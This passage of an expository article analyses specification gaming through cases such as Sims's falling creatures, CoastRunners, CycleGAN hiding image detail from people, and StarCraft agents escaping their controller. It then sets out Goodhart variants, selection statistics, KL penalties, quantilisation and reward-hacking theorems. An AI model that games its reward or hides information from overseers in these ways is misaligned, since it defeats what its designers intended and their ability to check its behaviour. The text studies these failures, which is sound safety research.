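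Dharna and colleagues concede that the line between a fault in the reward and a fault in the environment is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task jointly. They classify borderline cases by how they were fixed. In early experiments with the StarCraft battles, for instance, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent computer player then took over. Rewards rose as if the agents were learning to fight. The designers changed how the area's boundary worked, so the case counts as a fault in the environment. If the designers had instead penalised agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have counted it as a fault in the reward.

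A little notation helps to explain the difficulty. Let E(π) be the events that follow when an agent with policy π acts in the environment, and let R be the rule that turns events into a score. If chance plays no part, the optimiser works with

J(π) = R(E(π)).

The optimizer receives only the value of J, which doesn't show whether a high score comes from an odd event or from an odd way of scoring an ordinary event. A designer who wants some behaviour to score lower can change either E or R, and often both would work. For a creature that evolves its body, π has to include the body as well as the controller.

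Sims changed the environment, E, by letting his creatures drop to the ground before the test. Miconi and Channon changed the reward, R, by ignoring the first eighth of the test. If we classify a fault by what was changed to repair it, falling over was a fault in the environment for Sims and in the reward for Miconi and Channon, although the behaviour was the same. Lehman and colleagues list Sims's case under misspecified fitness functions, even though he did not change the fitness function.

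A more informative question is whether the score would have been right if the environment had worked as the designer believed. Correct physics would have removed the advantage of Sims's twitching swimmers, so the fault in their case was in the environment. The tall creatures would still have scored well by falling, so they belong with the flawed rewards.

The fault seems to lie more in the reward than in the environment, even if the environment was easier to fix, because the score would still have given credit to a tower that toppled itself after the test began. One could reasonably object that Sims may have assumed a creature would begin at rest, with no stored energy to release, and that the environment failed to enforce this. His fix supports that reading, because it worked without changing the score.

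The claw is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues treat it as a flawed reward because the reward came from human judgements, which were wrong. Yet the researchers changed what people could see and kept asking them to judge the same thing. CoastRunners, seemingly a clear case of a flawed reward, also depended on the environment. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. A designer therefore can't approve a reward without considering the environment, and a reward that worked in one environment may fail in another.

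### What the stories establish

Researchers used to pass such stories on mainly by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 cases, 16 newly documented and 10 from the public record. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *AI Finds A Way*, maintains a public list of specification gaming examples that is open to contributions.

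One reliable case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The CoastRunners researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race, but one trained agent scored highly without finishing. Such failures also occur with different optimisers, since GenProg used an evolutionary algorithm and the CoastRunners agent used reinforcement learning.

Dharna and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers had trained an image system called CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into the original photographs. A map has no room for all the detail in a photograph, but the system learned to hide the detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. In one example, black dots on a white roof were invisible in the map, where the roof looked plain grey, but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The optimisers in these cases have little in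 common except that each adjusts a system to do better on a numerical objective, so the cases probably arise from the gap between that objective and what people intended.

Different teams can run into the same problem. In a 2021 competition to build agents for NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player has to retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, winning was too rare to provide a training signal, so teams commonly trained on the game's points instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of progressing towards the amulet.

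The stories are better evidence of what happened than of why. Many come from the people who did the experiments, and anyone can check a video of a boat going in circles. Explanations are harder to check. In one robotics experiment, an adversary that applied forces to two agents appeared to push one much harder than the other, which raised its own score. The researchers never fully determined how it told them apart. Dharna and colleagues offer an explanation but say it is only a possibility.

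None of the collections gives a failure rate. The 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions show how selective the editors were, since everyone who replied had a surprising story and researchers whose robots simply learned to walk had nothing to send in. *AI Finds A Way* put out a call for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who might have one.

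Suppose researchers ran 2,600 experiments and 26 cases of gaming became known. If researchers reported every case, the rate of gaming was 1%. If they reported only one case in fifty, there were 1,300 cases and the rate was 50%. A collection of 26 anecdotes fits either rate, because it doesn't include the number of experiments or the proportion of cases that researchers report.

That proportion may well be small. Lehman and colleagues explain that academic papers usually describe only the final, successful experiments. Researchers fix the fault, rerun the experiment and leave out the first attempt. Readers of ordinary papers will therefore underestimate how often optimisation goes wrong, though the collections may lead them to overestimate it.

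Some failures also escape notice, so the known cases may be stranger than the typical one. Someone has to look at the behaviour to discover that a high score is undeserved, as the StarCraft researchers did after first mistaking rising rewards for progress. A burning boat that goes in circles is easy to recognise as a failure, but a robot that walks slightly worse than it could, because its reward is slightly wrong, will probably never appear in a collection.

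The collections are not independent of one another either, since they share some authors. *AI Finds A Way* also retells the stories of Sims's creatures and the elbow-walking robot, so a reader who adds up examples across collections will count some more than once.

Dharna and colleagues sometimes claim more than anecdotes can support. They compare the humanoid with the six-legged robot and conclude that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. That may be true, but two robots that moved without using their feet can't establish how often AI agents behave this way. Lehman and colleagues say digital evolution probably surprises people most often because researchers selected for something other than what they intended. They are experienced researchers whose view is worth considering, but they compare only kinds of surprise and don't say how many experiments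 produce any.

As a next step, Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey asking researchers how often they are surprised. This would reach people who have no good story to tell, but it would depend on their memories. Surprise is also a poor measure of failure, because researchers who expect a reward to be exploited won't be surprised when it happens, and unusually good solutions surprise people too. Ha's tables are more useful in one respect, because they list the score of every run in each experiment, including the mediocre ones, but he gives no such table for the runs without the 75% limit. To estimate how often the limit prevented a bad design, someone would have to repeat the experiment many times with and without it and watch how every walker moved.

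## Statistical theory: what happens when the highest score is selected

Anecdotes show that an optimiser sometimes picks a bad candidate with a high score, but not whether a more thorough search makes this more likely. We can address that question with a simple statistical model in which every candidate has a true value and a score, and the optimiser picks the highest score. We then calculate the winner's average true value, which depends on the errors in the score, particularly how often very large errors occur.

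### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can make a measure a worse guide to the goal it stands for. It expands a list that Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in 2017. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, illustrates one of the four with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The same team can illustrate the other three.

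Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects things besides the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for those things. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but ability also depends on speed, skill and much else, so the tallest candidate is probably a good player but probably not the best one.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches values so extreme that the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Some of the tallest people on record, for example, owed their height to a pituitary disorder and needed braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two cases. In one, the relationship changes at a boundary, as when the wind becomes too strong for an instrument and it starts to read too low. In the other, someone has fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data. Suppose the true value of a setting x is x − x²/20,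 and a designer who has only seen settings from 0 to 2 uses x itself as the score. The error in that range is at most 0.2, but the true value peaks at 5 when x = 10 and falls back to zero at x = 20.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, thick-soled shoes make a basketball player taller but don't improve their play. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. If it does, optimisation produces longer answers that are no better.

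In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. A player who knows how the team chooses may exaggerate his height. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The loan applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model also fit this variant.

### The best of N candidates

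In the regressional case, a candidate's score M is the sum of its true value G and an error ξ, so M = G + ξ. Suppose that G and ξ are independent, meaning that a candidate's value gives no information about its error. Suppose also that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If a candidate scores m, then G and ξ add up to m. They have the same distribution, so neither can account for more of the total than the other on average, and the expected true value is

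E[G | M = m] = m/2.

The winner's true value is therefore half its score on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, which gives the following averages for the highest-scoring of N candidates.

| Candidates | Best score | True value of that candidate | Highest true value among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
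| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score overstates the winner's value by 1.8 with 100 candidates and by 2.7 with 10,000, so a designer who takes it at face value will be more disappointed after a longer search. But the longer search still finds a better candidate, and no other way of using the scores would do better on average than picking the highest. Halving every score corrects the overestimate without changing which candidate comes first.

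If the values have variance a and the errors have variance b, a candidate that scores m has an expected value of ma/(a + b). When a = 1 and b = 9, the best of 10,000 candidates scores about 12 and has an expected value of about 1.2. Even then, selecting from more candidates raises the expected value of the top scorer.

The correlation between score and value does weaken, from 0.71 over all candidates to about 0.30 among the top 1%. Those candidates' scores are close together, so the differences between them are mostly luck. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of a vanishing correlation and a rising true value "benign". It hardly resembles what happened to the Bank of England's equations. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online commentary on Garrabrant's list, questions whether the original law was about the regressional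 variant. The objection is reasonable, since the formula m/2 remains correct however high the score.

More selection helps in this model because some candidates are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a case where no candidate is better than another. A system built on a language model repeatedly proposes changes to itself, tests them and adopts the one with the best result if it appears to be an improvement. Suppose every proposed change is slightly harmful, and equally so. Because the tests are noisy, some changes appear to help, and the system adopts them. Each adopted change shows a gain on the tests, but performance on fresh problems declines. If each change lowers performance by half a percentage point and the system adopts one in 60% of rounds, it loses 3 points in ten rounds. Testing more changes per round speeds up the decline, because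 the luckiest result is then more likely to look like a gain. A larger test set slows the decline.

### When large errors are common

Selection works only if good candidates are more likely than bad ones to reach a high score. If a score is a candidate's worth plus an error, a good candidate worth 1 scores above a threshold m when its error is above m − 1, and a bad candidate worth 0 does so when its error is above m. The table shows the good candidate's probability of scoring above m divided by the bad one's, for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the probability of an error above x is x^(−2.5) for any x above 1.

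| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, raising the threshold separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply. With exponential errors, it makes no difference. With power-law errors, it makes selection less reliable, because candidates that pass a high threshold usually do so through a rare, large error that could have lifted a good or a bad candidate past it. If half of all candidates are good, then with power-law errors good ones make up 85% of those that pass a threshold of 2, 64% at 5 and 57% at 10. As the threshold rises further, their share approaches 50%, the same as picking at random.

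Statisticians call an error ξ heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In symbols, e^(tx)·P(ξ > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors independent of them. With exponential errors, the expected true value of the selected candidates rises and then levels off, at about 0.9 by the paper's formula if the average error is 0.1. The paper calls this weak Goodhart, since further selection is useless but harmless. Power-law errors produce strong Goodhart, where further selection does harm. The expected true value rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at the average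 for unselected candidates.

The tail of the true values also matters. If both values and errors follow power laws and the values have the heavier tail, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme value, so the score is a very good guide to true value among the top candidates. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem only when they are large relative to the differences in true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If score and value have correlation ρ, the selected fraction should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). The limit is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. These limits do not apply to every kind of error. In the normal model above, the correlation is only 0.71, yet picking the best of a million still beats picking the best of a hundred. In one of their own examples, where both values and errors follow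 power laws, the rule gives a limit of about one candidate in 256, but harm appears only at about one in four million. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates doesn't determine how much selection is safe, because it contains little information about rare errors.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) tests these predictions on artificial data, with up to 512 candidates per selection. Its main tests used bounded true values and varied both the kind of error and its correlation with the score's target. Normal errors never made the true value decline, and errors with exponential tails on both sides mostly produced a plateau. The heavy-tailed errors came from Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value declined at all six levels of correlation. With 30, it kept improving throughout. The distribution with 30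 is still heavy-tailed by the definition above, so the true value would presumably decline with enough candidates. Experiments with too few candidates can therefore miss a failure that the theory predicts.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models know that a reward model makes mistakes, and a common precaution is to keep the trained policy close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the new policy gives output x with probability P(x) and the reference gives it with probability Q(x), the divergence is

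D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all outputs. It is zero if the policies are identical. Suppose the reference chooses between two answers equally often and the new policy chooses the first 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

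Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the divergence small doesn't limit how much a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target reward, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof requires a finite average reward under the reference policy, but it doesn't require errors to be independent of true value.

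Suppose, for example, that the reference policy earns a reward above x with probability x^(−3), so it earns more than 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A new policy behaves the same way 99% of the time and gives one of those outputs worth more than 1,000 the other 1% of the time. This raises the average reward by at least 10, and the divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), less a small correction, or about 0.15. A policy can achieve the same increase with less divergence, about 0.0003, by giving outputs worth more than a million once in 100,000 times. With a standard normal reward, raising the average by 10 through outputs above 1,000 would take a divergence of about 5,000, because such outputs are far rarer under the reference policy.

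If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference must have almost the same average true value. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve "catastrophic Goodhart", although the term does not imply that optimisation does damage.

They also prove a favourable result for cases where the reward is the sum of a true value and an error that are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. As β shrinks towards zero, the expected true value of the best policy then grows without limit. They obtain the same contrast when the optimiser keeps outputs above a threshold, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails.

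The unfavourable theorem proves that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, and the true value might then improve. Two open reward models they examined also appeared to give light-tailed rewards. A designer can rule out the problem by capping the reward, though this may create another misspecification. A trading program, for example, would receive the same reward for any profit above the cap.

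Picking the best of n outputs from the reference policy is safer in one respect, because it can make any output at most n times as likely. The policy in the example multiplied the probability of outputs worth more than 1,000 by ten million, whereas best-of-100 selection could multiply it by at most 100. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws.

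### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring results for light-tailed errors assume that a candidate's error is unrelated to its value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false in practice and give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. A score above 6 can come from a candidate worth more than 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. It can also come from a candidate worth between −1 and 1 with a large enough error (more than 5 if it is worth 1, more than 7 if it is worth −1), which is vastly more common. When the threshold is high, almost all the candidates above it are worth between −1 and 1, so the expected true value of those selected never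 exceeds 1, however high they score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that errors of this kind can do much more harm. In their construction, worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, but the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every true value, so a designer who checked only the mean and variance would not detect the problem. Because of the heavier tails, very high scores come mostly from very bad candidates, and the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

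They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows. The score came from a test that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the score and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539. This is a toy model with numbers chosen by hand, but the error is plausible because deploying an algorithm can change the people who use it.

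Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependent errors more systematically. If values and errors are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, a score of m corresponds to an expected value of

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When the values vary more than the errors, a + c is always positive, so selection keeps helping however the errors and values are related. If the errors vary more and have a strong negative correlation with the values, a + c can be negative. The score is then a bad guide even before selection becomes strong, and this would be visible in ordinary data.

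The other example has power-law errors that tend to be larger for candidates with low true values. As the threshold m rises, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls to zero, the lowest possible value, roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now sets how quickly large errors become rare. With b = 3, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected value by a factor of 100. With b = 5, it cuts it by a factor of 10,000, even though the errors have a lighter tail. Lighter tails therefore do not always make selection safer, because the result also depends on which candidates have the large errors.

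### Which variant describes the falling creature?

The regressional variant describes Sims's creatures poorly. It would explain a walker that scored well by luck, whose score would usually drop on a second test. But the simulator measured the falling creatures' speed accurately, and a second test would have confirmed it. Defining the "error" as all speed that did not come from walking would give tall creatures large errors, but it would not explain why selection led to bodies with such large errors.

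The extremal variant of Goodhart's law best explains why the agent grows tall and falls over. Among animals, distance covered is a good guide to walking, but selection for speed produced tall, rigid towers for which that relationship no longer held. Manheim and Garrabrant's change of regime fits particularly well, since beyond a certain body shape the speed came from falling.

The name "extremal" is slightly misleading here, though, because the score need not be extreme. By the toppling-rod calculation, even a 20-metre tower averages only 1 metre per second, an ordinary walking speed. Selection could therefore reach an extreme body without passing through any unusual score, and a designer who watched only for implausibly high speeds might have noticed nothing.

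Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant requires an intervention, and it applies to the mutations that made the creatures taller. Better walking makes an animal faster, but a mutation that lengthens a block raises speed without changing walking ability, just as thick soles raise a player's height. The failure did not depend on such mutations, though, since selection alone is enough for the extremal variant. If Sims had generated a huge number of random creatures and kept the fastest, he would probably still have found creatures that fell over, because a tall block is much easier to produce by chance than a gait.

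The adversarial variant fits the bankers and borrowers of 1971, but not Sims's creatures, which did not respond to the score.

### Quantilisation

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, an agent could aim for a good score instead of the best one. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a precise way to do this, called quantilisation. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because nobody had included crashes in its objective.

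A quantiliser needs a base distribution of reasonably safe actions, such as the actions people take when they demonstrate a task. It ranks these actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action is in the base distribution. When q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action in it.

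Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee. A quantiliser never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose actions cause harm that the proxy omits, and that this harm is never negative and averages k in the base distribution. The quantiliser's average harm is then at most k/q. With q = 0.1, this is ten times the base distribution's average, wherever in the distribution the harmful actions are. No policy under the same limit on likelihood achieves a higher average proxy reward.

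When the proxy is trustworthy, picking at random from the top fraction q gives a lower true value than taking the highest score. In the normal model, the best-scoring of 10,000 candidates has a true value of about 2.7 on average, compared with 1.9 for a random pick from the top 1% and 1.2 for one from the top 10%. With the power-law errors in the table above, a less selective pick can do better. If half the candidates are good, a random pick from the top 59% is good 85% of the time, but one from the top 0.4% is good only 57% of the time. Choosing q well therefore requires some knowledge of the rare errors, which the designer usually lacks.

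The guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's mistakes. If the proxy can underestimate an action's value by any amount, quantilisation loses its guarantee, and Carey shows that imitation has the best guarantee in that case. Even when quantilisation's guarantee holds, it is only as good as the base distribution. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million under that distribution, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could raise it to one in a thousand.

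Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the one that closely resembles Sims's case, the agent was a one-legged hopper and the proxy reward was its average forward lean. An agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned forwards and fell over. Quantilisers trained on people's demonstrations did better than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks. Plain imitation is the more relevant comparison, though, and a quantiliser clearly beat it only in the hopper task, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an earlier grid-based test in which a standard learner got stuck on a square with a false reward. A quantiliser earned much more true reward, though its results varied more.

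Quantilisation would not have helped Sims by itself, because he had no demonstrations of walking creatures. His natural base distribution was the random first generation, in which most creatures went nowhere. The top tenth of that generation would probably have included some that tipped over and few, if any, that walked.

His algorithm already selected mildly, keeping the best fifth of each generation instead of the single best creature, but it repeated this over many generations. Keeping a fifth ten times in a row is as selective as keeping one candidate in about ten million, and mutation added new bodies in every generation. Limiting selection in a single step therefore offers little protection if the optimiser can start the next step from the winners of the last.

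## Formal results for reinforcement learning

The statistical models treat candidates as separate draws, each with a value and an error. Policies in reinforcement learning are more closely related, because they all earn their scores by passing through the same set of situations. This makes it possible to prove which proxies are safe to optimise and how far an optimiser can optimise the others before causing harm.

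### Returns as weighted sums

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. For each action a in each state s, it specifies a reward R(s, a) and the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that these depend only on the current state and action, so a state has to include everything relevant about the past. In Monster Gridworld, a state would be the layout of the board and the number of shields the player holds.

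A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the average total reward it collects. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Let η(s, a) be the average number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way. The return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) η(s, a),

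summed over all states and actions. If a policy takes an action worth 2 points thirty times and an action worth −1 point ten times, its return is 50. The policy determines the visit counts η and the designer determines the rewards R. Most of the results below follow from the fact that the return is a simple weighted sum of the two. They also cover an agent that evolves its own body, if we treat the choice of body as its first action.

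### Hackable rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that differ in true return.

The table compares three policies for a land creature, using invented numbers. The designer wants the creature to crawl, and would rather it stand still than end up on its side.

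| Policy | True return | Speed from a standing start | Speed after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stand still | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the score is speed from a standing start, switching from crawling to falling raises it from 0.3 to 1.0 and lowers the true return from 10 to 0, so the score is hackable. The last column shows the result of Sims's remedy, in which the creature falls before the test begins. No switch among these three policies now raises the score while lowering the true return. Standing and falling score the same, which the definition allows.

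The repaired score becomes hackable again if policies can be randomized. Suppose a policy crawls 10% of the time and falls the other 90%. Its average speed after settling is 0.03 and its true return is 1. Standing still has a speed of 0 and a true return of 2, so switching from standing still to the randomized policy raises the score and lowers the true return.

To rule out every such gamble, the proxy would have to give standing still a score of exactly 0.06. That is its score for a policy that crawls 20% of the time and otherwise falls, which has the same true return as standing still, 2. If standing still scored any lower, the proxy would rank some worse gamble above it, and if it scored any higher, the proxy would rank it above some better gamble. When standing still scores 0.06, the proxy ranks all three policies and every mixture of them exactly as the true return does.

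Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The argument from gambles covers policies that make one random choice at the start and stick to it, but it does not directly cover policies that choose afresh at each step. In a corridor, for example, tossing a coin once and then walking left or right is very different from tossing a coin before every step. Skalse and colleagues need a more technical proof to reach the same conclusion for policies that choose at each step.

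The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies by considering only those whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best. It also applies if we consider only nearly deterministic policies.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite process. If at least two of them have different visit counts, every true reward has a nontrivial unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies in exactly the same way. We can find one by gradually altering the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. Speed after settling is one such proxy for the three policies in the table.

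Even in a finite set, few simplifications are safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

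The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. A more serious limitation is that the definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that no optimiser would ever compare. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that solved climate change might have a low proxy return and a high true one, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem implies that these rewards are almost certainly hackable, but not that they cannot be safely optimised, because, as they acknowledge, a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

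### The bicycle that went in circles

A proxy can rank all policies correctly even if it differs from the true reward. When the true reward is rare, designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called shaping. Some of these additions leave the ranking of policies unchanged, while others let the agent collect rewards for progress without getting closer to the goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing task. The agent observed the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how both were changing, and it could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. Its only reward signal was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

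In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) added the task of riding to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of this result in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on an earlier paper of the same name.

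Suppose the goal is a kilometre away, and the agent earns 1 point for each metre its bicycle moves closer but loses none for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. If the agent rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. It earns about 60 points per lap, so after 17 laps it has earned more than it would have by riding to the goal.

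The paper that Klassen presented, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, provides a way to prevent this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards only changes in it. In the notation of *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, a move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then earns 60 points on the half of the lap that approaches the goal and loses 60 on the other half, so circling earns it no net reward.

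The same cancellation happens on any route. Over n steps, the extra rewards with their discounts add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is less than 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy that starts in state s₀ therefore receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stays 100 metres from the goal for ever earns 1 point per step. With discounting, this is worth 100 points in total, which is also the total bonus for riding to the goal and staying there.

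*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer who adds any other kind of reward for moves between states cannot guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

The points in CoastRunners can't come from a potential, because the boat gains them on a lap that returns it and the targets to their earlier state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an intermediate step can cause a severe failure of this kind. In its example, an agent earns a large reward M for reaching a goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward matches the true reward everywhere except at an intermediate state, where it gives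 M/20.

Suppose M is 100 and each trip to the goal requires 1,000 steps of waiting. Pursuing the goal then earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate state earns 5, so the policy with the highest proxy return never reaches the goal. The failure depends on the long wait, because if a trip took only 10 steps, the goal would earn 10 per step and the same mistake in the reward would do no harm.

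A designer can easily satisfy the main condition of the shaping theorem, because the potential can be any function of the state. But shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If Sims had added a potential-based bonus for raising a limb to his score for speed, the falling creatures would have ranked the same. Even with the ranking unchanged, training may not find the best policy.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

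Most proxies rank some policies wrongly, but optimising them may still help for a while. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true return often rises at first and then falls.

A policy's visit counts can serve as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a policy's return increases as its point moves in that direction. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, and at an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

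Suppose each policy is a point in a field with a straight fence along its northern edge. The proxy reward points 10 degrees east of north and the true reward 30 degrees west of north, so the angle between them is 40 degrees. An optimiser that follows the proxy crosses the field in a straight line. Each metre raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by cos 40°, or about 0.77.

At the fence, the optimiser can no longer go north, but it can still raise the proxy return by moving east along the fence. Each metre east adds only sin 10°, or 0.17, to the proxy return. The true reward points 30° west of north, so each metre east also lowers the true return by sin 30°, or 0.5. An optimiser that crosses 10 metres of field gains 7.7 in true return. It loses 5 of that in its first 10 metres along the fence, and after another 10 metres its policy is worse than the one it started with.

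The proxy return rises throughout, but the true return falls because the optimiser has used up the improvements on which the two rewards agree. Unlike in the statistical models, this doesn't depend on luck or measurement error. In a polytope with many sides, the path can bend many times, and the true return may keep rising after several bends. But Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path of steepest ascent. Later movement is therefore at a wider angle to the direction of the proxy reward, which is why more optimisation pressure makes a decline in the true return more likely.

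In "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning", Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward harder lowers the true return. They used small artificial environments, including grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 squares and randomly generated processes with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. True return declined in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

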